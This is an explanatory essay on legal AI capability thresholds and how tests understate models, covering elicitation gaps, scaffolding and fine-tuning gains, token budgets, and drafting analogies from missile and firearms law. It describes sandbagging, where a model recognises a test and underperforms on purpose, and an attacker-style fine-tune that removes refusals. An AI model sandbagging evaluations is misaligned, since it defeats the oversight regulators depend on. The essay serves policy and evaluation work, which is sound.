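# Ruling on whether an AI system crosses a legal capability threshold when tests may understate it

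## Capability thresholds in law and how tests can understate a system

A capability determination is an official ruling on whether an AI model crosses a capability threshold, the level of ability at which legal duties begin. For instance, a law might place extra duties on the developer of any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without expert help. Most of the evidence for deciding whether a particular model can do that will be test results. These are unreliable, mainly because a model can perform much worse in a test than it would when other people use it.

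A regulator or a security agency usually decides whether a system crosses a legal threshold. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can make the ruling, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) explains. In the United States, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the task to the director of the National Security Agency. Either way, the official starts at a disadvantage. Much of what the developer knows about the model's training data, safety problems and internal test results stays inside the company, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

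A ruling that a model crosses a legal capability threshold can have mild or severe consequences. At the mild end, the developer must notify the government that the model exists. It may also have to let outside examiners test the model before release, or adopt safeguards such as vetting users and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) from theft. At the severe end, the government blocks the release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that US Senate negotiators want to give the federal government that power. The Trump administration had already done something similar in June 2026 with export controls, a much older tool. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, those controls forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. *What Should Be Done* (2026),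 from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, attributed Fable's removal to security fears.

### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, an examiner might give a model copies of 100 programs, each with a security flaw, and score it by the number it breaks into.

A model's score depends heavily on how the examiner runs the test. Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance. For example, the examiner might reword instructions that the model has misread. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a way to plan. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a calculator app, which improves a model's mathematics without changing the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, which changes the model itself and usually costs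 a small fraction of the original training. A team that wanted a better attacker could train the model on a few thousand written accounts of break-ins.

Under-elicitation is a low score caused by weak testing, with no intent to hide anything. For example, if an examiner lets a model write attacks but never run them, it may fail repeatedly when seeing one error message would have been enough for it to succeed. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test, either by the model itself or arranged by its developer. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a model that recognises a hacking test and does badly on purpose. Researchers have since produced sandbagging in experiments.

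The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the performance that a stated actor could reach with the same model. Suppose the examiner records 20 break-ins out of 100, and a skilled criminal group with its own tools and a month to work would get 60. The gap for that group is 40 points, but for a teenager with a chat window it may well be zero. The gap is therefore defined only for a specified actor, and a score means little without a description of the testing. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, says that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is "really just a claim about a testing configuration."

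### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a program during a test, that proves it can, however clumsy the test was. A failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because a model can do something if there is at least one way of getting it to do so, and no examiner can try every way.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities (it can do at least this much) but not an upper bound, because there is no principled method for telling whether the testers have got the best out of a model. More fine-tuning, better scaffolding or a new way of interacting with the model might let it pass a test it had failed. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) described this point as commonplace in the field.

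A failed test has at least three possible explanations, all of which can produce the same score. The model may lack the ability. The test may be at fault because of poor instructions, missing tools, too little time or a bad grader (Mahran notes that a benchmark score can change with the grader even when the answers stay the same). Or somebody may be concealing what the model can do.

Mahran argues that a model can hide an ability it has but cannot fake one it lacks, just as someone who cannot taste the difference between two wines cannot pretend to over a long enough tasting. Mahran also proves that no evaluator who sees only behaviour can detect an *exact* imitation of a weaker model. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is therefore assuming that the model is not hiding it.

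A test that finds no dangerous ability can still be useful. Barnett and Thiergart accept that if the worry is misuse by people, the examiner only has to be better than the attackers at drawing out the dangerous ability, which is much easier than finding everything the model could do. They think this is feasible in principle against amateurs but doubtful against states, and they judged it "extremely likely" that the evaluations of 2024 were missing things. If the worry is a model acting on its own, being better than human attackers is not enough, since the model might use abilities that no human tester ever found.

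Scores can also overstate a model's skill. One cause is data contamination, in which benchmark questions leak into the training data and the model may have already seen the answers. Another is bad question design. Bengio and colleagues mention multiple-choice formats that let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. So success on a task shows that a model has an ability only if the task was a fair sample of that ability. Even then, it is evidence about tasks of that kind, and real networks are not drawn from a standard question set.

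An official who doubts that a system's success on a test was real can retest it with new questions. If the official instead doubts a failure, a more thorough test may also end in failure, which would leave the same doubt.

Secrecy is the simplest protection against leaks, but developers can hardly plan around a threshold they cannot see. The American benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 are classified, which should keep the questions out of training data. But four months after the order, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, noted that the government had still not released its framework and that outsiders could not say which models it covers. Tech Policy Press, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (2026), suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rougher screen,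 based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether to expect a review.

### Ability, tendency and harm

What a model can do, what it tends to do and what harm would follow are separate questions that people often confuse. For example, a model may be able to write working ransomware but nearly always refuse because its developer trained it to. Whether anyone is harmed also depends on factors such as how many people have access, how determined they are and whether the likely victims keep good backups. If the developer is asked whether the model can write ransomware, replying that it refuses describes only its tendency (which researchers call propensity), and replying that nobody has been attacked yet describes only harm.

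A capability determination concerns only what the model can do. Law has a decent reason to treat this separately from whether the model refuses, because a refusal doesn't remove the ability and users can sometimes get past it by rewording a request. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI followed this approach. Its definition of a dangerous model applied even to models with safeguards meant to keep users from the dangerous ability.

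Older fields of regulation make a similar distinction between hazard and risk. Hazard is the harm a thing can do by its nature, and risk also accounts for how likely that harm is in actual use. A finding that a model can write ransomware is about hazard, while whether potential victims have backups affects the risk.

Ability and tendency are easier to separate in law than in the laboratory. An examiner who wants to measure ability sees only behaviour, and tendencies shape behaviour. A refusal during a test looks like a failure unless the examiner marks it differently. Sandbagging is also a tendency. So although the official does not have to rule on what the model tends to do, they must account for it as a source of error in measuring what the model can do.

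### Why use capability at all

Because capability is hard to measure, a legislator might reasonably prefer to base the duties on something else. The most popular candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists its advantages: compute is a number, others can verify it, and the developer can estimate it before training starts and so know early whether the law will apply.

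Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a compute threshold can stop tracking the risk it is meant to capture. Better training methods produce highly capable models with less compute, and these fall below the threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it use more compute while it answers, which Bengio and colleagues identify as a challenge to any threshold based on training alone. American export controls had a similar problem. In the 1990s, the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial machines kept catching up, so the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly. The measure itself eventually became outdated, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best."

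Company size is even easier to check, since revenue is in the accounts, and a threshold based on it spares small firms the paperwork. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares state laws and a federal draft that use revenue floors. But a revenue floor has no connection to the model itself, so it can miss a dangerous model owned by a small firm, particularly if the firm built it by fine-tuning someone else's, and can cover a harmless model released by a large firm.

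A law could also apply only after a model has caused actual harm. Such a law requires no predictions and never burdens a model that hurts nobody. But it acts late, which is a serious drawback when the harm is an epidemic or a collapsed power grid. Proof can be difficult even afterwards, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and because responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build on it and the users. A law could instead use predicted harm, or risk, as its trigger. In theory this is the best-targeted trigger, since it would leave out models that are highly capable and demonstrably safe, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes risk as even harder to measure than capability.

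Capability thresholds fall between these. Capability is much more closely tied to the danger than compute or revenue is, and a capability threshold can apply before anyone is harmed. It also does not have to change when training methods do. But nobody can measure a model's capability with certainty. Nobody can measure it at all until the model is trained, so a capability threshold does little to govern training itself. Drafters often hedge by combining triggers. At one stage California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model above a compute threshold and also any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform similarly.

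### The two ways to get it wrong

A missed crossing is a ruling that a model is below the threshold when it is actually above it, and a false alarm is the reverse. Both are errors in applying the law. A badly written definition is a separate problem, because it can leave out dangerous models or include harmless ones even if every ruling under it is correct.

In the example of the 100 programs, the law's duties might begin at 50 break-ins by a skilled criminal group using the model. If the official relies on the score, the model that scored 20 for the examiner but would reach 60 for the group is a missed crossing. Another model would be a false alarm if it scored 70 because half the test had leaked into its training data, and even the criminals could reach only 30 with it on fresh programs.

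If a model crosses the threshold undetected, the legal duties never begin, and a dangerous model is released without the safeguards the legislature wanted. A false alarm delays the developer and costs it money, and it also deprives the public of the model's benefits. When a false alarm blocks release, as with Fable and Mythos, the public's loss is large, whether or not the security fears in that case were sound.

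With tests of a given quality, the official can reduce missed crossings only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Ruling against every model that scores above 15 would catch the model that scored 20, but also models that could never score above 25, no matter who used them. Several AI companies faced a similar choice over their own models in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, in effect preferring a possible false alarm to a possible missed crossing. Only better testing can reduce both errors, with stronger elicitation to reduce missed crossings and fresh questions to reduce false alarms.

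The errors also come to light differently. A developer whose system is wrongly ruled to have crossed the threshold will complain at once, and will bring lawyers and test logs. If a crossing is missed, nobody has an obvious reason to complain, and the error emerges when a later examiner with better tools tests the system again or when somebody uses the ability.

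## What should count as a system's capability

In the earlier example, an examiner got 20 break-ins out of 100 from a model, and a skilled criminal group would get 60. If the legal threshold is 50, whether the model crosses it depends on which of those numbers the law counts. More testing can't settle that, since both numbers may be perfectly accurate. The legislature has to choose, and it has four candidates. With invented figures, the clauses for the break-in test might read:

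- Observed score: "A model has the capability if it broke into 50 or more programs in an evaluation that the agency ran or accepted."
- Best known elicitation: "A model has the capability if it would break into 50 or more programs under the most effective elicitation, including scaffolding and fine-tuning, that anyone knew of on the date of the ruling."
- Stated actor: "A model has the capability if three professional programmers with a copy of its weights could use it to break into 50 or more programs within 60 days and for no more than $100,000. Any tools, data or other models that they could obtain within those limits count."
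- Theoretical maximum: "A model has the capability if any modification of it, or any combination of it with other tools, data or models, could enable it to break into 50 or more programs, whatever the cost."

Drafters have mostly left the choice open. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous performance. It did not say for whom the modification had to be easy. The EU AI Act, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes it, refers to capabilities evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies." That phrase could mean the test somebody ran or the best test anybody could have run.

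### The score and the theoretical maximum

Counting the observed score as the capability rewards developers for testing badly, although the score has the advantage of being in the log, where nobody can dispute it. Suppose two firms have identical models. One firm gives its model a debugger and ten attempts at each program, and records 55 break-ins. The other allows a single attempt with no tools, and records 20. Only the careful firm now has legal duties. Under this definition both rulings are correct, so an appeal or a retest would have no error to fix, even though the two models are equally dangerous. Differences of this size do occur. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which new scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one kind of software flaw from 5% to 71%.

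An agency could write the test protocol itself, so that no developer could choose a weak one. This works until attackers have better methods than the protocol uses. The protocol will then understate what they can get the system to do.

The theoretical maximum has the opposite fault. It covers almost every system, and a legislature that wants to regulate every model can do so without setting a threshold. Somebody with an unlimited budget can change all of a neural network's adjustable numbers, which amounts to training a new model inside the old one. On that reading, a large translation model has the capability to break into networks. So does a spam filter, if "any combination" lets someone connect it to a model that is already good at break-ins. A developer could never prove that a system lacks the capability, because no test gives an upper bound on what a model can do.

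A standard based on the best known elicitation methods avoids both extremes, and it is roughly what a conscientious examiner aims for anyway. But it doesn't limit what a method may cost or specify who would be using the system. A $20 million method would therefore count even if no ordinary criminal would pay for it. The standard would also exclude an obvious improvement that nobody has tried, though a criminal group would probably find it within a month. The clause must also specify whose knowledge counts, because the best methods may be known only to the developer. If the statute counts only published methods, the developer benefits from keeping its own secret.

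### Missile range

Missile export controls do use a maximum, and it works fairly well there. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among exporting countries to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the farthest distance the design allows, regardless of any limits the operator places on its use. The MTCR's annex handbook (2017) gives 300 kilometres as one of the thresholds. A manufacturer therefore cannot bring a 400-kilometre missile under that threshold by promising that the buyer will fly it only 250 kilometres. The annex also addresses the trade-off between range and payload, since a missile with a lighter warhead can fly farther.

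Part of this applies to AI. Refusals that the developer trained into a model and clauses in the terms of service are both limits on use. An official can disregard them, just as an export officer disregards a promise about flight plans.

The maximum itself does not carry over to AI models. Engineers can calculate a missile's range from its fuel, engine and weight, and the limited fuel makes that range finite. Nobody can calculate a model's best performance from its weights. The missile is also a fixed object, so adding another rocket stage makes it a different missile with its own range, but it is much less clear which changes make a different model. A model with better instructions or a better scaffold is plainly the same model, but whether it is still the same after further training is disputable and a matter of degree. If officials exclude all these improvements, they are back to something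 close to the observed score, but including them all gives a theoretical maximum with no physical limit comparable to a missile's fuel capacity.

Politics has also influenced missile control, even though its limits are based on physical quantities. In July 2020 the United States reinterpreted the guidelines to move drones with top speeds below 800 kilometres per hour from the strictest class to a looser one. It did so partly to sell more of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

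### "May readily be converted"

American firearms law comes closer to the stated-actor definition. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. Under a Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) regulation, 27 CFR 478.11, "readily" means that the conversion is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy," though not necessarily the quickest or easiest. The regulation lists eight factors: time, ease, expertise, equipment, availability of parts, expense, how much of the object has to change, and whether the process would damage or destroy it.

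In a 2022 rule, the ATF applied this test to kits of parts from which people build pistols at home. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued, arguing that the Act could not cover any such kit, however complete. The Supreme Court ruled against them 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). It held only that the rule is not inconsistent with the Act on its face, because at least some kits qualify. The majority's main example was a kit called "Buy Build Shoot." In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

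The majority decided whether 21 minutes was quick enough by comparing the kit with starter guns, which fire blanks and which the Act expressly covers. Someone with no special knowledge can convert a starter gun to live fire in less than an hour. The kit took no more time, skill or equipment than that, so it qualified too. The majority declined to say where the line falls for less complete kits, and compared the difficulty to deciding when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) notes that a particular kit may still fall outside the law.

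So the actor is a novice with household tools and about an hour to work. A test like this also covers more as technology improves. When Congress passed the Act in 1968, the equipment for making a reliable gun at home was far too expensive for most people, as the Supreme Court observed, and 3D printing and reinforced polymers have since changed that. The same statutory words now cover objects that nobody could readily have converted then. The coverage of a capability clause that refers to tools the actor "could obtain" would expand in the same way.

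The comparison fails for software because it assumes an obvious purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. The Act applies only to a "weapon," so it excludes nail guns and toys however easily someone might convert them, and the majority relied on the kit's obvious purpose. A model that finds security flaws so that a company can fix them will find the same flaws for an attacker. Drafters who borrow "readily converted" therefore lose the part of the test that excludes ordinary tools.

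A bigger problem is that software can be copied. Every buyer of a gun kit has to do the conversion again, so a kit that needs a gunsmith is out of reach for most buyers. But once one skilled person publishes a scaffold or a fine-tuned copy of an AI system's weights, a novice can convert the system in the time it takes to download the files. The typical user's skill is therefore a sensible thing to measure for guns, but a poor guide to what typical users of an AI system will soon be able to do.

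### Four hard cases

Suppose one company offers a model only as a hosted service and another publishes a model with identical weights for download. Someone who downloads the model can fine-tune it in private for months, while a user of the hosted version works through the company's interface and may lose the account. The draft stated-actor clause nevertheless gives the programmers a copy of the weights in every case. Otherwise, the hosted model could fall below the threshold while the downloadable one crossed it. The duties that begin at the threshold may include protecting the weights from theft, so a developer whose secure hosting kept its model below the threshold would have no duty to keep the hosting secure. Experts also believe, according to Barnett and Thiergart, that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. The official can take hosting into account later,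 when deciding which safeguards are enough. The other three definitions treat the two models alike without such a provision, provided that the examiner tests both in the same way.

Suppose the official rules a model below the threshold, and six months later a stranger publishes a scaffold that raises its score to 60. Under the observed-score definition, the ruling stands until somebody reruns the test. Under best known elicitation, the ruling was correct when made but is now out of date. Under the theoretical maximum, the model was over the threshold from the beginning. The stated-actor definition gives the most useful answer, though also the most awkward. If the three programmers could have written the scaffold within 60 days, the original ruling was a missed crossing, which the publication exposed. If they could not have, the ruling was correct but no longer holds, because the programmers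 can now get the scaffold for free.

A statute that uses either the stated actor or best known elicitation thus needs a way to reopen rulings. Reopening may be enough for a hosted model, but it comes too late for a downloadable one, because copies are already on other people's computers. For a downloadable model, the official has to forecast the effect of foreseeable tools before the release, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that even small advances in elicitation can cause sudden jumps in what models do.

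The third case is a fine-tune that costs 1% of the original training. A percentage is the wrong unit because the sum depends on what the model cost to train. For a $5 million model it is $50,000, which the three programmers can afford, and for a $500 million model it is $5 million, which they can't. Best known elicitation would count both fine-tunes if the method was known, while the observed score would count only a fine-tune the examiner had done. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 set fixed thresholds for fine-tuning. It treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least three-tenths of the computing power that brought an original model under the bill. A 1% fine-tune of a $100 million model would have cost $1 million and so created no new covered model. A dollar threshold also has a problem,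 because computing gets cheaper. The $100,000 in the draft clause will buy more fine-tuning each year, so the definition will tighten without anyone deciding that it should.

Finally, two models may cross the line only together. Suppose the programmers get 40 break-ins with model A, which is good at finding flaws, 35 with model B, which is good at exploiting them, and 55 with both. Tested separately, neither model would cross. Best known elicitation gives no clear result, because the clause does not specify whether a second model is part of a scaffold. The theoretical maximum covers A, B and every other model that anyone could add to them. Under the stated-actor clause, both cross if the programmers can get hold of both. But that clause would also cover a spelling checker running at the time, so it must count a model only if the programmers would have fallen short without it. If A has a close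 rival on the market, though, each developer can truthfully say that the programmers would have managed with the other's model, so the clause must also disregard substitutes.

Firearms law has a rule for combinations, but it places the duty on whoever has all the parts. The ATF regulation's definition of a machine gun includes "any combination of parts from which a machine gun can be assembled," if one person possesses or controls the parts. A company that sells A and B as one product is in much the same position, and an official can test that product as a single system. But if the developers are strangers and a criminal combines their models, a rule about possession does not bring either developer under the safeguards.

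### Revealing an ability or creating one

Suppose an examiner fine-tunes the model on 3,000 written accounts of break-ins and its score rises from 20 to 60. The model may already have been able to do the work, and the training only stopped it from refusing or got it used to the tools. Or the accounts may have taught it something it didn't know. Which of these happened matters a great deal for best known elicitation, because if the training created the ability, the examiner has measured a different model from the one the developer built.

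Some evidence can separate the two. The examiner can start with the content of the training data. Fifty examples of a model agreeing to help, with no technical detail, can't have taught it to exploit a memory error. The examiner can also check whether the gain extends to kinds of flaw that the accounts don't cover. Another test is to give the same 3,000 accounts to an older model that everyone agrees is incompetent. If its score also rises to about 60, the skill came from the accounts.

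Fine-tuning will often both reveal an existing ability and create a new one. A model that already understands networks learns more from each account than one that doesn't, so the resulting ability depends on both the old knowledge and the new data, and there is no natural point at which revealing turns into creating. Drawing the line at changes to the weights doesn't help. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model with partial skill at the components of a dangerous task may pick up the missing pieces from text in its instructions, without further training. They also note that fine-tuning requires examples, so it cannot bring out a kind of attack that no human has yet thought of. A score that stays at 20 after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the model had no hidden ability.

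The ATF faced a version of this question with the KG-9, a semi-automatic pistol. Federal law counts a gun as a machine gun if it can be "readily restored" to automatic fire or is "designed" for it. The agency read "restored" as covering guns that had once fired automatically, and "designed" as covering guns that never had but whose features made them easy to convert. It put the KG-9 in the "designed" group, but the pistol's history affected only which word applied, not whether it was a machine gun.

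A stated-actor clause can work the same way. The ruling then depends on whether the programmers could produce the ability within their limits, not on whether the model had it before the fine-tuning, and the training data are one of the parts they would need. If the 3,000 accounts are on public forums, the programmers can collect them in a week, and the model crosses the threshold. If the accounts come from an intelligence agency's secret archive, the programmers can't obtain them, and the model doesn't cross on that evidence. This also seems fair to the developer, since much of the ability in that case came from the archive.

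### Choosing the actor

All of this depends on who the actor is. A teenager with a chat window might get the model to carry out 20 break-ins, while a state's cyber command might get it to carry out 95, so the choice of actor can decide the ruling before any test begins.

Amateurs are the easiest actors to test for, but testing only for them leaves out the criminal groups that do much of the damage. States are the most dangerous actors, and their secret methods make them the hardest to test for. A state may also have no use for the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that sophisticated attackers may find it simpler to do the work themselves unless the model exceeds human ability or makes attacks much cheaper.

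That exposes a flaw in the draft clause. If three programmers were good enough to break into 50 programs by hand, a model they had open but didn't use would still cross the threshold. The more skilled the chosen actor, the more often the clause catches harmless models. Requiring that the programmers would fall short without the model fixes this flaw too, but then the clause is too lenient if the actor is very skilled. A model that enables novices to break into programs competently adds nothing for people who are already better than that. A statute therefore needs to consider at least a novice and a professional team, with the model crossing if it enables either to reach a threshold they would otherwise miss.

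The clause also needs to define "could" as a minimum probability of success. Suppose that a team like the one in the clause has a 1% chance of success with a certain model. If 1,000 such teams try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or more than 99.99%, even though it would be natural to say that any one of them could not do it. If the model's weights are downloadable, the team that succeeds can publish its method for the other 999. An agency can't measure a chance that small directly, because ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 failed trials in a row, or $30 million at $100,000 a trial. It will have to run a few trials and infer the success rate.

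A recent ruling suggests that a list of factors, like the one in the firearms regulation, is riskier in court than numbers like these, even though the numbers look more arbitrary. In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the ATF's definitions were unconstitutionally vague because the regulation did not say how to weigh its eight factors or where the line fell. The ruling, quoted in The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, said the test came down to "guesswork and intuition." The Supreme Court had upheld the same rule a year earlier, but nobody had asked it to rule on vagueness. Schwaar (2026) stresses in *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer Gun* that the Texas decision protects only the plaintiffs and a few named products. O'Connor also relied on the right to bear arms, which has no obvious counterpart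 for AI models. Still, a developer whose model an agency had ruled "easily modified" would make the same complaint about vagueness, with some justification.

A statute could let an agency define the actor, but it has to do so explicitly. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, American courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of a 2010 dispute over whether a three-horsepower motor is a "small electric motor." The Department of Energy said it was, and won because the court deferred to it. Today the judges would decide for themselves, as they would with "easily modified." Even an agency with clear authority usually needs several months to several years to change a regulation, so its description of the actor could be out of date before it took effect.

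With these changes, the stated-actor clause might read: "A model has the capability if either reference team, given its weights, would have at least a 1% chance of using it to break into 50 or more programs within that team's limits of time and money, and would not have that chance without this model or a substitute for it. The agency shall set the skill, time and money of a novice team and a professional team, and review them every six months. It shall reopen a ruling when new tools, data or models become available to either team."

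The clause is still written as if a human is in charge. A team's skill and budget would not limit a model that acts on its own. To cover that danger, the statute would need a separate clause that treats the model as the actor and bases its limits on the computers, money and time it could obtain without permission.

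## How far scaffolding, fine-tuning and extra computing raise test results

An official applying the stated-actor clause has to estimate how much better a model would perform for a professional team than it did for the examiner. Researchers can measure part of this gap by testing the same model twice and changing only the scaffolding, the training or the computing budget. The differences they have found range from zero to more than 60 points out of 100. These comparisons cover only under-elicitation, not sandbagging.

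*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts gains on different tests into a common unit, because ten extra points on a mathematics exam are hard to compare with ten on a hacking test. Suppose a model scores 40% on its own and 55% with a calculator. If reaching 55% without the calculator would have taken five times the training compute, the calculator has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5. Most of the techniques surveyed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning a model for these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, although some techniques made the model 100 times as expensive to run.

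These estimates are rough because the survey relied on other people's published results. The unit also overstates the value of narrow techniques. A calculator might improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would, but it wouldn't help the model break into networks, whereas the extra training would help with nearly everything. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later used the same unit for early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and estimated their gain at roughly 10 times the training compute on three mathematics and science benchmarks. A follow-up to the 2023 survey, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, concluded that there was too little data for good forecasts. It recommended finding out how well the techniques combine and testing dangerous abilities directly.

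### Scaffolding

A new scaffold raises a score most when the original test lacked something the task plainly needs, such as a way to run commands. In the GPT-4 Turbo case mentioned earlier, a new scaffold raised the success rate from 5% to 71%, and Barnett and Thiergart add that the rate reached 100% with several attempts.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) made a more controlled comparison, testing five models under the same three scaffolds. The models answered the same 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general office-type tasks such as searching the web and reading files, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second had the model write a full plan before starting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, Claude Opus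 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while the difference for GPT-5.5 was about 6 points.

The 28-point difference excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of its poor results. Still, the results went against Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the three Anthropic models, the most capable gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions.

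METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, got a very different result on software tasks. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial products, each tuned by a model's developer for its own models. Neither product was much better, so the comparison gave no sign that METR's choice of scaffolds had made its published scores too low. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold, a simple loop, in 50.7% of resamples of the data. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples.

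METR's good starting setup probably explains much of the contrast. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff prepare for a full evaluation: they choose a scaffold using a small practice set and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. If an examiner has done this work, someone else's new scaffold is less likely to raise the score substantially than if the examiner had used the default settings.

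### Fine-tuning

Besides removing refusals and teaching new skills, fine-tuning can make a model more reliable at things it already does occasionally. (It can also recover an ability that a model is deliberately hiding, which is a separate problem.)

Fine-tuning can make a model much more reliable. *Beyond Compression* (2026) reports on Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model, before and after training to imitate another model's mathematical work. Its score with one attempt per problem rose from 10.5 to 68.4, about the same as the untrained model's score of 68 when it had 224 attempts at each problem and needed only one success. With 224 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored 94, which suggests that the training also enabled it to solve new problems.

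Hacking results are more modest. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-14B, on artificial records of hacking exercises and tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string. The model's success rate on a single attempt rose nearly fourfold, from 2.0% to 7.7%.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss, which would let anyone fine-tune the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist training data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. This is in effect a stated actor, with far more money than the three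 programmers in the draft clause.

The team first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. The team then trained it in two dangerous domains using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. In biology, the model answered expert questions with a web browser, and in cybersecurity it attempted 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line.

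Biology scores rose substantially. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. The two models scored about the same on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

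The training raised the score on professional-level cybersecurity challenges by less than the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model scored 0% unless the team gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures involved general skills rather than hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, and it had already been trained extensively in those skills. The team tried several other methods, such as letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but none added more than four points.

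OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach its "High" capability level in either domain. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. OpenAI then released the weights. It also noted that another downloadable model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. That argument would fail under the draft clause, which disregards substitutes.

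Few developers have published anything as thorough, and an official could reasonably give the study a lot of weight. But it doesn't establish an upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that better scaffolds exist and that an attacker could restore the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The comparison with o3 places gpt-oss below "High" only if o3 is below it too, and OpenAI rated o3 using tests that could themselves have understated its capabilities.

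### More tokens

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Examiners usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each task to control costs. A model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was about to succeed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has studied how extra computing affects results on hacking tasks. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, it raised the limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the first 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings,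 so each doubling would add about 5.4 points.

Attackers can afford this. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so ten attempts at each of the 100 programs in the running example would cost about $10,000, a tenth of the programmers' budget in the draft clause.

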